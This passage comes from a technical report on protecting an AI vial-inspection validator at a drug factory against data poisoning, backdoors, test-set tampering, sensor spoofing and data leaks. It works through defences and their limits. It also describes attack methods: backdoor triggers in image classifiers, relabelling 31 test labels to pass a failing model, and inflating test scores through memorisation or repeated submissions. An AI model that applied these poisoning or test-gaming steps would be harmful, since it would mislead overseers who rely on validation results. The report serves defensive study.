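Deep k-NN removes a picture if its label disagrees with the labels of the most similar pictures. Meta-Sift ranks pictures by how clean they appear, and in this comparison it discarded the 1,000 lowest-ranked. EPIC drops pictures whose effect on training is unlike that of other pictures. It removed 40% of the collection, including 60 of the 500 altered pictures.

The percentages in the last column need caution because each comes from 20 trials, so 5% is a single success. All four defended models were also five to seven percentage points less accurate than the undefended one, even the one for which Deep k-NN had removed only 225 pictures. Removing so few pictures should barely affect accuracy, so some of the drop probably comes from a difference in how the models were trained, which could also have weakened the attack. Whatever the cause, a factory whose model passed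 by half a percentage point can't accept a five-point drop in accuracy.

### Cleaning from verified examples

SAGE found far more of the altered pictures because it started with a small set that experts had examined closely, including some pictures they had confirmed as poisoned, instead of assuming that a large reference collection was clean. The standard set had 22 pictures, with two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.

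A separate model, trained on other images, turns every picture into 256 numbers, so that software can measure how similar two pictures are. Each unchecked picture then gets a score from the verified ones:

poison score = similarity weight of the poisoned examples ÷ similarity weight of all verified examples

The weight rises steeply with similarity, so the closest examples largely determine the score. If the poisoned examples have a combined weight of 3 and the clean ones 1, the score is 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75. SAGE removes every picture that scores 0.5 or more. Checking 50,000 pictures took four minutes.

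Against attacks that target a single chosen image, SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 altered images and removed no more than 2% of the collection. Between a third and a half of the removed images were unaltered, which is a small loss out of 50,000. Results against backdoors were weaker. One backdoor's success rate fell from 91% to 13%, but three others fell from around 90% or more to between 27% and 46%. A factory could not accept a validator that releases even 27% of cracked vials carrying a backdoor's mark. One rival method, FLARE, reduced the success rate of all four backdoors to about 10% or less, but the resulting model was right only about half the time.

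SAGE also needs a known poisoned example to start, so it is better suited to cleaning up after a discovery than to routine screening of new data. The clean examples have to cover every class, which on a vial line probably means verified examples of every glass type and fill level. When Han and colleagues picked the clean examples at random, the method threw out 1,500 to 2,200 clean pictures instead of a few hundred. The method also assumes that poisoned pictures resemble one another. An attacker could make them more varied, though this might make the attack less effective, and Han and colleagues have not tested it. They warn that performance may decline on images unlike everyday photographs, and pictures of vials under inspection lamps are certainly unlike those.

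### Scanning the finished model for a backdoor

When the factory buys a model without seeing the training data, it can only examine the model itself. Neural Cleanse, a well-known scanner from 2019, searches for the smallest mark that makes the model put almost any picture into a given class. If one class needs a far smaller mark than the others, the scanner reports a possible backdoor. According to Han and colleagues, Neural Cleanse assumes that the user has 1,000 verified clean pictures.

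This method works poorly for accept-or-reject decisions. In a model with 100 classes, one unusually small mark stands out against 99 others, but a vial model has only two classes, so there is just one other mark to compare it with. The two marks should differ anyway, because a thin dark line really can turn a good vial into a defective one, whereas hiding a crack ought to take a larger change. The factory can still check whether a small mark well away from the crack turns "reject" into "accept". If one does, the factory has reason to refuse the model, whether the cause is a planted backdoor or a natural weakness. Finding no such mark is less informative, because the trigger may not be a small mark. In the face-spoofing attack, for example, it was a whole image.

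Further training on trusted pictures can weaken a backdoor that nobody has found. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) reports that small amounts of clean data significantly reduced the effect across a range of models, and that this required no knowledge of how the attacker had poisoned them. In language models, Souly and colleagues saw the effect decline more slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. However, the factory can't measure how much of an unknown backdoor is left, and the retrained model has to go through validation again as a new model.

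### Separate partitions and a majority vote

The remaining method limits the effect of each bad picture that gets through. The factory divides its 20,000 pictures into 200 partitions of about 100 and trains a separate model on each. The 200 models then vote on every vial. A fixed rule assigns each picture to a partition based only on that picture's content, so adding one picture never moves another. An inserted picture can therefore influence only one model and its one vote.

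Suppose that without any tampering the models would vote 170 to 30 to reject a cracked vial. Every vote that the attacker turns takes one from the majority and gives one to the minority, so the gap of 140 shrinks by two:

inserted pictures needed for a tie = (170 − 30) ÷ 2 = 70

With 69 inserted pictures, the worst possible result is 101 to 99, and the line still rejects the vial. With 70 it is 100 to 100, which the factory should also treat as a rejection. This mathematical guarantee holds whatever the inserted pictures contain, and nobody has to find the trigger. Altering an existing picture can count twice, because the new version may fall in a different partition and so affect both, which means the guarantee for this vote covers only about 35 alterations.

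The vendor's 100 dotted pictures exceed the guarantee's limit of 70, but the attack might still fail. If the pictures are distributed at random, they reach only about 79 of the 200 partitions. About 67 of the models trained on those partitions would have voted to reject, and even if the attack flipped all of them, reject would still win 103 to 97. One dotted picture among 100 may also be too few for a model to learn from.

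Splitting the data this way lowers accuracy, because each model is trained on only 100 pictures. About ten of those show defects, which is very few for learning what cracks, particles and wrong fill levels look like. The guarantee is also weakest where it matters most, on defects that are hard to detect. A hairline crack might split the models 105 to 95, and then six inserted pictures are enough to release the vial. Using 50 partitions would give each model 400 pictures, but a similar majority of 42 to 8 would withstand only about 17 insertions. The factory also has to run 200 models on every picture, which means at least 20 million runs a day for 100,000 vials.

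Voting protects only as long as the models are separate. A labelling firm that falsifies thousands of labels can affect every partition. If the developers build all 200 models on the same pretrained encoder, a backdoor in that encoder can change all 200 votes, even if every picture in the factory's own collection is clean. To keep the guarantee, the factory has to train every model from scratch on its own 100 pictures, which reduces accuracy further.

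## Protecting test data, measurements and results from tampering

A model trained on clean pictures can still let cracked vials through if somebody falsifies its test, changes its settings or feeds it a false picture. These attacks often need less skill than poisoning because the attacker doesn't have to predict what the model will learn, and may only have to change one number.

### Passing a bad model with 31 labels

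Suppose the vendor's model catches 950 of the 1,000 defective vials in the test set. Its catch rate is 95%, so it fails the 98% requirement. Somebody who can edit the labels looks up the 50 defective vials that the model missed and relabels 31 of them as good. The test set now contains 969 vials labelled "defective", and the model caught 950 of them:

950 ÷ 969 = 98.04%

The model now passes. The attacker needed to change at least 31 labels, because 30 would give a result of 950 ÷ 970 = 97.94%. Those 31 labels belong to 0.5% of the 6,000 pictures. The results for good vials also improve slightly, because the model accepted all 31 relabelled vials and those decisions now count as correct.

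If an attacker only relabels missed defective vials as good, counting the labels would expose the change, because the test set should contain 1,000 defective vials. A more careful attacker also finds good vials that the model wrongly rejected and relabels the same number of those as defective. Each pair of changes removes one missed defect and adds one detected defect, so the numbers of good and defective vials stay the same. Thirty pairs raise the detection count from 950 to 980 out of 1,000, or exactly 98%.

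Blind relabelling of a random sample, as for the training pictures, works here too. If a second inspector examines *n* of the 6,000 pictures and recognises every defect, then

chance of missing all 31 altered labels ≈ (1 − *n*/6,000)³¹

An inspector who checks 550 pictures has a 95% chance of finding at least one altered label. At ten seconds a picture, this takes about an hour and a half. However, the defects that the model missed are probably the faint ones. If the inspector recognises only half of them, the sample has to grow to about 1,100 for the same 95% chance. Relabelling the whole test set takes about 17 hours, which is a modest amount of time for a test that decides whether the model goes into service.

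PIC/S's draft Annex 22 asks for label checks that ensure "a very high degree of correctness" and suggests using several independent experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests. For a hairline crack that barely shows in the picture, a laboratory leak test is the best of these. Annex 22 was still a draft in August 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a vendor's guide.

One wrong label is a good reason to check the rest, but it doesn't prove tampering, because honest labellers also make mistakes. If nearly all the errors make the model look more accurate, the factory should suspect an attack, though the same pattern can arise innocently when faint cracks mislead both the labellers and the model.

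### Sealing the test set with a hash

A hash exposes the same change without anyone looking at a vial. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same number, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file that matches it. (Older functions such as MD5 and SHA-1 are unsuitable, because researchers have built pairs of different files with the same hash. A vendor could prepare a good model and a bad one as such a pair.)

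To seal the test set, quality staff list the hash of each picture beside its label, then hash the whole list and record the final hash. On the day of the test they repeat the calculation, and even one changed label produces a mismatch. If they kept the original list, they can compare it with the new one line by line to find the 31 changed labels. The calculation has to include the labels because this attacker didn't edit any pictures, so hashing only the picture files would show no difference.

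The reference hash must be stored where the attacker can't write. If it's in the same folder as the labels, anyone who can change the labels can also compute a new hash and save it over the old one. For electronic records that people sign on paper, the draft revision of PIC/S's *Annex 11*, the rules on computerised systems, suggests printing the hash on the signature page. A signed page in the quality department's cabinet works well here too, since neither the vendor nor an IT administrator can change it electronically.

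The hash proves only that the labels haven't changed since staff sealed them. If the labelling firm had already marked a cracked vial as good, the hash would still match. But tampering is much less effective before the model is run, because nobody yet knows which 50 vials it will miss. If a bribed labeller marks 31 random defective vials as good, the model would have caught about 29 of them anyway, so its measured catch rate stays close to 95%. The factory should therefore finish its independent relabelling and seal the test set before anyone runs the model on it. It needs the relabelling as well as the seal, because a labeller who picks the vials with the faintest cracks will hide more of the model's misses than one who picks at random.

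### The scoring program

An attacker can also falsify the score calculation without changing the labels. A rigged scoring program might exclude 31 missed vials as "unreadable", which again gives 950 out of 969. It might also count an undecided result as a catch, or print 98.5% regardless of the results.

A hash of the approved program detects later edits, but not a fault that the vendor put there before approval. Recalculating the result reveals such a fault. The test computer exports one row per picture with the label and the model's score, and somebody who doesn't work for the vendor applies the threshold and counts the correct detections in a separate spreadsheet. The draft Annex 22 covers only models that give identical outputs for identical inputs, so running the model again on another computer should also reproduce the scores, apart from small rounding differences.

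In the draft, PIC/S also wants the factory to approve a test plan in advance, including the acceptance criteria and calculation method, and to investigate and justify any failure to use all the test data. If the approved plan specifies 1,000 defective vials, the factory has to explain a result based on 969.

### Digital signatures and their keys

A hash doesn't show who approved a file, and every computer that checks the file needs a trustworthy copy of the reference hash. A digital signature solves both problems with a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key, and anyone may have the public key. Signing software hashes the file and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. The line computer later hashes the file it received and uses the public key to check that the signature matches this hash. If somebody changed the file, the check fails, and only the holder of the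 private key can make a new signature that passes.

The US National Security Agency and other US, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies recommend signing the original data and having each person who revises it sign the new version (NSA, 2025). On the vial line, an inspector who corrects a label would add a signed new version to the collection and leave the old one in place.

The private key belongs in a hardware security module, a device that makes signatures but doesn't release the key. The line computer needs only the public key, so the private key shouldn't be stored there. The public key isn't secret, but it must be protected from replacement. An attacker who substitutes their own public key can sign a bad model with the matching private key, and the line computer will accept it. Storing the public key in write-protected memory prevents this, as does a certificate from an authority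 that the line computer already trusts.

Signatures can fail in several ways. An attacker can steal the signing key. Some components of Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, carried valid signatures made with keys stolen from two hardware companies. A security module prevents the key from being stolen, but an intruder logged in as the quality manager can still use the module to sign a false file. Signers may also approve files they haven't examined. An old model with a known weakness keeps its valid signature, so the signed information should include a version number, and the line computer should reject earlier versions.

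Drug makers already use "electronic signature" in a slightly different sense, where a person re-enters a password and the system records the name, date and meaning, such as "approved". If the signature is only a database entry, an administrator may be able to change the signed record and leave the signature in place. PIC/S would require a changed record to appear as unsigned, which a digital signature over the record's full contents makes possible.

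### Which signature schemes to use

Every signature scheme depends on a mathematical problem that is too hard for a forger to solve, and AI has begun to find easier solutions than people expected. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was one of nine candidates in the third round of a NIST selection process (Moody, Alagic and colleagues, *Status Report on the Second Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes*, 2026).

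The signature scheme HAWK is based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The AI model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that experts had missed in two years of review. This took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The attack reduced the expected work of recovering a private key for the smallest version, HAWK-256, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys were still impractical to attack, but they would have to double in size to provide the promised security, which removes much of HAWK's appeal. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack endangered no existing signatures, but it shows why a factory should avoid schemes that are still under review.

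The older schemes, RSA and those based on elliptic curves, still work but have a limited future, because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break them. Ordinary computers are much further from breaking them. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit RSA number in September 2026. RSA keys in current use have at least 2,048 bits, and the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* estimated on 1 December that a 2,048-bit number is about 35 billion times harder to factor.

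NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve schemes at all approved key sizes after 2030 (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*). US federal agencies must move the signatures on their most sensitive systems to quantum-resistant schemes by the end of 2031 (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*). These dates don't bind drug makers, but their archived records are also at risk. Anyone able to forge an RSA signature in 2036 could produce an approval that appears to date from 2026. Drug makers can prevent this by re-signing old records with a newer scheme while the old signatures are still trustworthy.

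For new systems, the main choice is ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024. The smallest version's signatures are 2,420 bytes, compared with 384 for RSA with a 3,072-bit key, according to slides by NIST's Regenscheid (2026). Signing a record for each of 100,000 vials a day would add 242 megabytes, which is small compared with the size of the pictures.

ML-DSA also depends on lattices. Anthropic reported that the HAWK attack doesn't affect lattice cryptography in general. However, by 1 December, CIRG, a panel of 21 cryptographers that assesses reported breaks, had published an initial assessment of Anthropic's findings on lattice cryptography. A factory should read that assessment before committing to ML-DSA alone.

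Hash-based signatures are a more cautious choice for files that are signed rarely and kept for a long time, such as approved models. Their security depends only on the hash function. SLH-DSA is NIST's general hash-based standard. NIST also approves LMS and XMSS for signing software and firmware, according to PQC Mandate Tracker's *NIST SP 800-208*. Both require a new one-time key for each signature, so restoring the signing computer from an old backup could cause it to reuse a key, which could let an attacker forge signatures.

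As of December 2026, it is therefore reasonable to sign the daily records with ML-DSA and model releases with SLH-DSA. The factory can also sign a release with both and require both signatures to be valid, so that a forger has to break two schemes based on unrelated mathematics. Its software should let staff replace a scheme without rebuilding the line.

### The model file, the threshold and the second approver

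A test result applies only to the combination of model file, threshold and image-preparation software that was tested. If the vendor tests one model and installs another, or an engineer raises the threshold after the test, the 98.5% result in the validation report does not apply to the system in use.

The factory can record the approved parts in a release file, which lists the hashes of the model, the software and the test report, along with the threshold itself and a version number. Quality staff sign the file. When the line computer starts, it checks the signature, recomputes the hashes, compares the threshold and stops if anything differs. This detects a swapped model or a raised threshold, but not a backdoor that was already in the model when staff signed the release. A check at start-up also misses later changes, so file monitoring has to continue during operation. An intruder with full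 control of the line computer can remove the check, which is a good reason to have a separate computer read the settings back.

Line engineers sometimes have legitimate reasons to change the threshold, so the factory can't forbid all changes. Requiring two people to approve each change makes a dishonest one harder. One engineer enters the new value and a reason. The system creates a new release file and shows a second person the old value, the new value and the test result at the new setting. The second person signs that exact file from a separate account. The line computer accepts the release only if it carries two valid signatures from different people.

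Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of bribing, deceiving or hacking any given approver. Requiring approval from two particular people lowers the attacker's chance of success from 10% to 1%. Accepting any two of three approvers, so that one can go on holiday, raises it to 2.8%. These figures assume that the approvers are independent. They often aren't, since the same manager may pressure both to approve so that the line keeps running, or the second may sign whatever the first sends.

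An administrator who can create accounts or reset passwords can also act as both people. PIC/S partly addresses this by asking that people who do GMP work have no administrator privileges. The administrator should also be unable to add approval keys alone.

### Audit trails that nobody can rewrite

The results database changes with every vial, so the factory can't approve a fixed version of it. Instead, the factory can make sure that new entries never replace old ones. NSA recommends an append-only, cryptographically signed ledger for changes to AI data, and the same design suits an audit trail.

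In one common version, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(contents of entry *n* + hash of entry *n* − 1)

Here H is the hash function, and the plus sign means joining the data. Suppose entry 500 records that an engineer raised the threshold, and somebody later deletes that record. The hash of entry 500 changes, so it no longer matches the copy inside entry 501. Updating that copy changes the hash of entry 501, which breaks the match with entry 502, and so on to the last entry.

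A database administrator who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recompute all the later ones to produce a consistent false history. To limit this, the system sends the newest hash, perhaps every hour, to a separate computer owned by people outside the database team. The administrator can then rewrite at most the last hour of entries without creating a mismatch. The outside copy also reveals when the last entries have been cut off, because the shortened log would otherwise look valid.

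PIC/S would require an audit trail to include the old and new values and the reason for each change. No user should be able to edit the trail, and switching it off should create an entry. Somebody not directly involved in the work should review it, normally before the batch is released. An audit trail doesn't block changes, so it only helps if a person sees an entry such as "threshold raised" in time and asks why.

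The trail also contains only what the software reports, so an intruder who bypasses the application and edits the database directly may leave no entry. The line computer can reduce this risk by signing and numbering each verdict before sending it. The administrator then can't change a "reject" to an "accept" without invalidating the signature, and a deleted verdict leaves a gap in the numbering.

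A physical count is a simpler way to check totals. If the line works properly on the day when 3,000 vials are defective, it rejects about 2,955 of them. An administrator might change the database total to 900 to avoid an investigation, but the rejected vials are still in the bin. Somebody who counts them without first seeing the database will find the difference.

### False readings from genuine equipment

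All these controls start after the measurement arrives. If an attacker alters a reading between the sensor and the validator, an approved model with the right threshold can work correctly and still base its result on false data.

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, hid its sabotage from the people running Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed how the centrifuges operated, which damaged them, and replayed readings it had recorded during normal operation so that the displays looked normal. The replayed values were plausible because they were real measurements, so an AI validator given the same readings would have had no grounds to raise an alarm.

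In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) did something similar with CT scans, training one image-generating model to add signs of lung cancer and another to remove them. Three radiologists then read 80 scans, 60 of them altered, without knowing about the tampering. They found cancer in 89 of 90 readings where the team had added it and missed it in 81 of 90 where the team had removed it. (The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for removal.) Even after learning of the attack, the radiologists misdiagnosed 60% of the added cancers and 87% of the removed ones in a further set of 20 scans.

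The team also gave the first 80 scans to a prize-winning cancer detection model. It reported cancer in all 30 scans where the team had added signs of cancer and missed it in 26 of the 30 where the team had removed them. A human reader is therefore a poor safeguard if they see the same altered scan as the model.

The team also tested whether an attacker could reach the scans. With a hospital's permission, they took 30 seconds to hide a small computer between a CT scanner and the hospital network, then intercepted a scan of a medical dummy. The scan was unencrypted. The hospital's software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them that encrypting this traffic was not common practice. Hospital networks may have improved since this 2019 study, but an attacker on a vial line would be in the same position, between the camera and the image store.

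### Signing at the sensor

Encrypting the connection would have stopped the hidden computer from reading or altering the scan, but it wouldn't stop malware in the archive, where the software has already decrypted the scan. Mirsky and colleagues recommend having the scanner sign each scan, since the signature stays with the file all the way to the reader. The standard format for medical scans already supports signatures, but the team had not seen any hospital archive use them. They add that the viewing software must check the signature.

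On the vial line, the camera would hold a private key and sign every picture. Signing the picture alone would stop alterations but not a Stuxnet-style replay, because yesterday's picture of a sound vial still has a valid signature. The signed data therefore must also include the camera's identity, the time and a running number. If picture 48,210 arrives when picture 112,003 is due, the line computer rejects it. The computer can also send the camera a new random number for each picture and require the signature to cover it. Old recordings would then fail the check because they were signed before the number was generated.

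Many existing cameras can't sign their images. A factory can attach a signing device to the camera's output, but the short cable between them is still open to attack and needs physical protection. Signing doesn't help if somebody has replaced the software inside the camera, because the camera will sign the false picture. It also doesn't protect against tampering in front of the lens, such as a printed mark, a dimmed lamp or a photograph of a good vial.

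### Comparing with an independent measurement

A second measurement can expose a false reading even when the reading has a valid signature. It works best if it uses a different physical effect, a separate cable and a computer with different administrators, because the attacker then has to falsify both measurements consistently. A second camera on the same network as the first may add little protection.

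In steam sterilisation, for example, the temperature of pure saturated steam determines its pressure, which is about 2.05 bar at 121 °C and about 1.69 bar at 115 °C. If an attacker replays a reading of 121 °C while the chamber is at 115 °C, an untampered pressure gauge will read more than a third of a bar below the pressure expected at 121 °C. The comparison needs some tolerance because instruments drift. If the factory ignores differences equivalent to less than one degree, an attacker can still hide an error of almost one degree.

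The factory could take a random sample of the vials the camera has accepted and test them for leaks on separate equipment. If an attacker holds rejects to 1,000 on the bad day with 3,000 defective vials, 2,000 of the 99,000 accepted vials are defective, or about 2%. Testing a sample of 150 then has a 95% chance of finding at least one defective vial, assuming the defects are cracks and the leak test finds every crack.

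The same sample is very unlikely to reveal a small loss of performance. If the catch rate falls from 98.5% to 95% on an ordinary day, only 25 of about 99,500 accepted vials are defective, and the factory would have to test roughly 12,000 vials to have the same 95% chance of finding a defective one.

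## Controlling who can read the training and test data

Hashes and signatures don't stop anyone from copying a file. A copy of the test set can help the model vendor pass the test with a bad model, and a copy of the training data can help the filling contractor get cracked vials accepted by a good model.

### How a copied file leads to a wrong verdict

Suppose the vendor's model has a true catch rate of 95%, so it should fail the 98% requirement. The vendor trains it on some of the defective test pictures until it has memorised them, which means it rejects those exact pictures whether or not it has learned to recognise the defect. If it has memorised a share *m* of them, then

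measured catch rate = *m* × 100% + (1 − *m*) × 95%

If the model has memorised 60% of the pictures, it scores 60% + 38% = 98% and passes. On the production line, where every vial is new, it still catches only 95%. Memorising all 1,000 pictures would give a score of 100%, which might look suspicious, so a careful vendor would have the model memorise far fewer.

A much smaller leak is enough if the vendor knows which pictures the model gets wrong. The 95% model misses 50 of the 1,000 pictures, and memorising 30 of those raises its score from 950 to 980. This can happen without bad intent. If the model fails its test and a quality engineer sends the vendor the missed pictures for training, the next version may pass the same test while hardly improving on new vials.

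Training data is useful to a different attacker, the filling contractor, who wants a printed mark that makes the validator accept a cracked vial. Testing marks on the real line produces rejects that somebody may notice. With the factory's 20,000 labelled pictures, the contractor can train a substitute model and test thousands of marks on it in private. A mark that misleads the substitute may well mislead the original too, because both learned from the same examples. The contractor could also build a substitute without the pictures, by collecting the real validator's verdicts on many inputs.

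The pictures also reveal which defects are rare in the training data. Suppose only 4 of the 2,000 defective training pictures and 8 of the 1,000 defective test pictures show a crack in the neck of the vial. The approved model missed 15 of the defective test pictures, so it could have missed all eight neck cracks and still passed with 98.5%. A contractor who knew this, and whose machine cracks necks, would know that its cracked vials have a good chance of passing inspection. Keeping the pictures secret only hides this weakness, so the factory should also photograph more cracked necks.

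### What a model reveals about its training data

An attacker can learn something about the training data from the finished model alone. Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on than about new ones. In membership inference, an attacker uses this difference to judge whether a particular example was in the training data.

The strongest widely used version is the Likelihood-Ratio Attack, or LiRA. The attacker trains many "shadow" models that imitate the target, half of them with a given picture in their training data and half without it. The attacker then checks whether the target's confidence in that picture is closer to the confidence of the models trained with it or without it. The attack is measured by its true-positive rate, which is the share of training examples it identifies, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of other examples it mistakes for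 training data.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) compares three ways of training the target model against an attacker with 256 shadow models. The results are for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| How the target was trained | Loss on new pictures ÷ loss on training pictures | Accuracy on new pictures | Training pictures identified |
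|---|---|---|---|
| As in earlier research on the attack | 71 | 93.6% | 10.3% |
| With stronger measures against overfitting | 1.9 | 94.1% | 2.7% |
| The same, starting from a pretrained model | 1.4 | 97.0% | 0.5% |

Loss measures how wrong or unsure a model is, and overfitting means learning details of the training examples that don't help with new ones. Measures against overfitting, such as varying the colours and angles of the training pictures, made the model slightly more accurate and reduced how much it revealed about its training data. The third model also had a different design, so pretraining may not explain all of the last improvement. A factory can calculate the loss ratio in the first column of numbers without running an attack, and Jebreel and Sánchez recommend it as a simple warning sign.

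Even these figures overstate the attacker's success, because they assume a decision threshold tuned on the target's own training data. When the attacker had to set the threshold from the shadow models, and only 1% of the candidate pictures were training data, about a third of the identifications on the second model were wrong. LiRA also depends on the attacker knowing how the target was trained and copying it closely. *ImpMIA* (2025), which proposes an attack that doesn't need this knowledge, reports that without it LiRA identified only 0.17% of CIFAR-10 training pictures at a false-positive rate of zero.

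Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, go further and conclude that membership inference is a weak threat under realistic conditions. They require an attack to work on an accurate model that isn't overfitted, to be right at least 95% of the time, and to be within the attacker's resources. They also require the training data to cover a whole population, since otherwise the attacker can't be certain that a matching record belongs to the person in question. That last condition seems too strict. An insurer who learns that somebody was probably in a data set of cancer patients could act on that without being certain.

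When a validator is trained on patients' scans or records, revealing that a patient's data was in the collection can reveal a diagnosis. Such disclosure hardly matters for the vial line, because nobody is harmed if a stranger learns that a certain vial was in the training data.

A more ambitious attacker tries to reconstruct the training examples themselves. One method works from the model file, using traces that training leaves in the model's parameters. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) found that reconstructions improve as the network gets wider, but its demonstration used 100 training examples, while the factory has 20,000. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) proved that a well-known attack of this kind has many equally good solutions, some of them far from the real data, so the attacker needs to know roughly what the examples look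 like in advance. This is easy to know for vials, which all look much alike, but an attacker who already knows it has less left to learn.

Language models can leak training data more directly, by repeating passages they have memorised. An attacker can have the model generate a lot of text, then use membership inference to pick out the passages most likely to come from its training data. Wang and Luan trace this approach to a 2021 study. A document grader trained on suppliers' confidential files could therefore reveal parts of them to anyone allowed to query it. The risk is greatest for text that appears many times in the training data, so removing duplicates before training reduces it.

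### Data exposed in 2026

Training and test data can also be exposed in simpler ways than these attacks, through ordinary break-ins and careless publishing. Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and model evaluations, lost Meta as a client because of a breach, according to Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. The breach was a supply-chain attack in March, in which the attackers got in through something the company used, and Meta had not resumed work with Mercor by late July, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿*. A supplier that handles both training and evaluation is a particularly attractive target because one breach could expose both sets of data. The vial factory would create the same risk if it had one firm label both its training pictures and its test set.

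In the other case, the credentials were in public data sets, so no one had to break in to find them. The security company Truffle Security scanned every public data set on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI training data, and published the results in June 2026. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports 221,303 working passwords, keys and other credentials in 6,003 data sets. One credential gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data that, by the company's estimate, covered about 3.7% of the world's population. Truffle Security sells software for finding such secrets, but it counted credentials that still worked, which is stronger evidence than counting text that looks like a password.

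Some of the credentials let anyone who could read the data change widely used software. Similarly, if a log file in the factory's training folder contained the password to the results database, someone who could read the folder could change the results. Scanning a collection for credentials before sharing it takes little effort. If the scan finds one, the factory has to cancel it as well as delete it, because somebody may already have a copy.

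### Encryption and its keys

Encryption makes data unreadable without a key. NSA and its partner agencies recommend it for AI data in storage, in transit and during processing, and name AES-256, a cipher with 256-bit keys, as the usual standard. On the vial line, encrypted storage protects the pictures if somebody steals a disk or backup tape, and an encrypted connection protects them on the way from the camera.

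Encryption protects data only if access to the keys is also controlled. If the key to the training pictures is on the same server as the pictures, an intruder who copies the server gets both. In a common two-layer arrangement, each collection has its own data key, and a master key that never leaves a hardware security module encrypts the data keys. To open the test set, the server sends the encrypted data key to the module, which checks the request, records it and returns the decrypted data key.

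Separate keys limit the damage from one theft, since the key to the training pictures doesn't open the test set. Storage administrators can move and back up the encrypted files without being able to read them, because quality staff decide who may use the keys. When the factory retires a disk, it can destroy the key instead of overwriting every file, a method the NSA calls cryptographic erase. Losing a key by accident also makes the data unreadable, so the factory needs a guarded backup of every key for as long as it has to keep the records.

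None of this stops a person who is allowed to read the data from copying it. The system decrypts a picture for any account with permission, even if the labeller is copying pictures instead of labelling them, or an intruder has logged in with the labeller's stolen password.

In 2026 intruders stole internal credentials from Fireworks AI, a company that helps developers run open AI models, and used them to get into Uber's account there. They took personal information about at least 7,870 people in three US states, according to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026). Ofonagoro's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (2026) describes the breach as the company's second security incident and reports that it also exposed some customers' conversations with Notion's AI assistant. The breach exposed customers' data rather than training sets, but an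 intruder could also use stolen credentials to open an encrypted training set.

### Giving each account as little as possible

Encryption can't stop someone who logs in with a stolen account, so the factory should limit what each account can reach. Security engineers call this least privilege. Each person or program gets only the access needed for the current task, and only while the task lasts.

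Each of the factory's five labellers handles 4,000 training pictures over, say, two weeks. If every labeller's account can permanently open all 20,000 pictures, one stolen password exposes the whole collection. Limiting each account to its labeller's own 4,000 pictures and closing it after two weeks reduces that exposure to at most a fifth of the collection, and only while the account is open. The labelling screen can also show one picture at a time without a download button. A labeller can still photograph the screen, but copying 4,000 pictures that way takes days.

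The training program needs all 20,000 pictures, which makes its account the most valuable to steal. The account should therefore work only from the training computer, and no person should be able to log in with it. A second check at login, such as a hardware key, protects the accounts that people use.

Masking reduces the harm when limits on access fail. NSA describes replacing sensitive details with realistic but false ones, so the data remain useful for training. A hospital can remove patients' names before sending scans to a labelling firm, although a rare condition combined with an age and a postcode may still identify a patient.

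### Keeping developers away from the test set

The test set needs stricter rules because access that is harmless for other data makes the test result meaningless. Section 6 of PIC/S's draft Annex 22 sets such rules for drug makers, and they apply to everyone who trains or tunes the model (the draft calls tuning "validation").

Under the draft, the factory can keep the test set independent by collecting it after development has finished or by setting aside part of a larger collection before training begins. Collecting it afterwards is safer because the vendor can't train the model on pictures that don't exist yet, and it also exposes earlier cheating. Of 300 newly collected defective vials, a model that really catches 98.5% of defects would miss four or five on average. The vendor's model, which catches 95%, would miss about 15, however well it had memorised the old test set. However, collecting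 300 real defects takes time when only one vial in 200 is defective.

If the factory sets pictures aside first, it is essential under the draft that employees who develop and train the model have never had access to them. The store must control access and log every access and change, and no copies may exist outside it. Taken literally, the ban on copies would rule out a backup, so the factory should define the store as including its backup and protect both the same way. The factory should also write the access rule into its contract with the vendor, because the vendor's engineers aren't the factory's employees. Quality staff can then run the delivered model on a computer with no network connection and tell the vendor only the totals.

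Even totals reveal something if the vendor can try often enough. A model with a true catch rate of 97% has about a 3.4% chance of reaching 98% on 1,000 defective pictures by luck. If the vendor submits 20 such versions and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.034)²⁰ ≈ 50%

The versions would probably share many errors, which lowers the figure, but a vendor can raise it again by adjusting each version in response to the previous score. The draft calls for a record of which data the factory used for testing, when and how many times. With that record, an inspector can see that the model passed on its twentieth attempt.

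Under another clause, a vial used in training should not appear in the final test, unless the features the model uses are independent. Ferrari and colleagues took 180 pictures of each strip of vials. If a developer shuffled those pictures and put a tenth of them in the test set, the model would be tested on vials it was trained on, even though no picture appeared in both sets. The factory should therefore split the pictures by vial, not individually.

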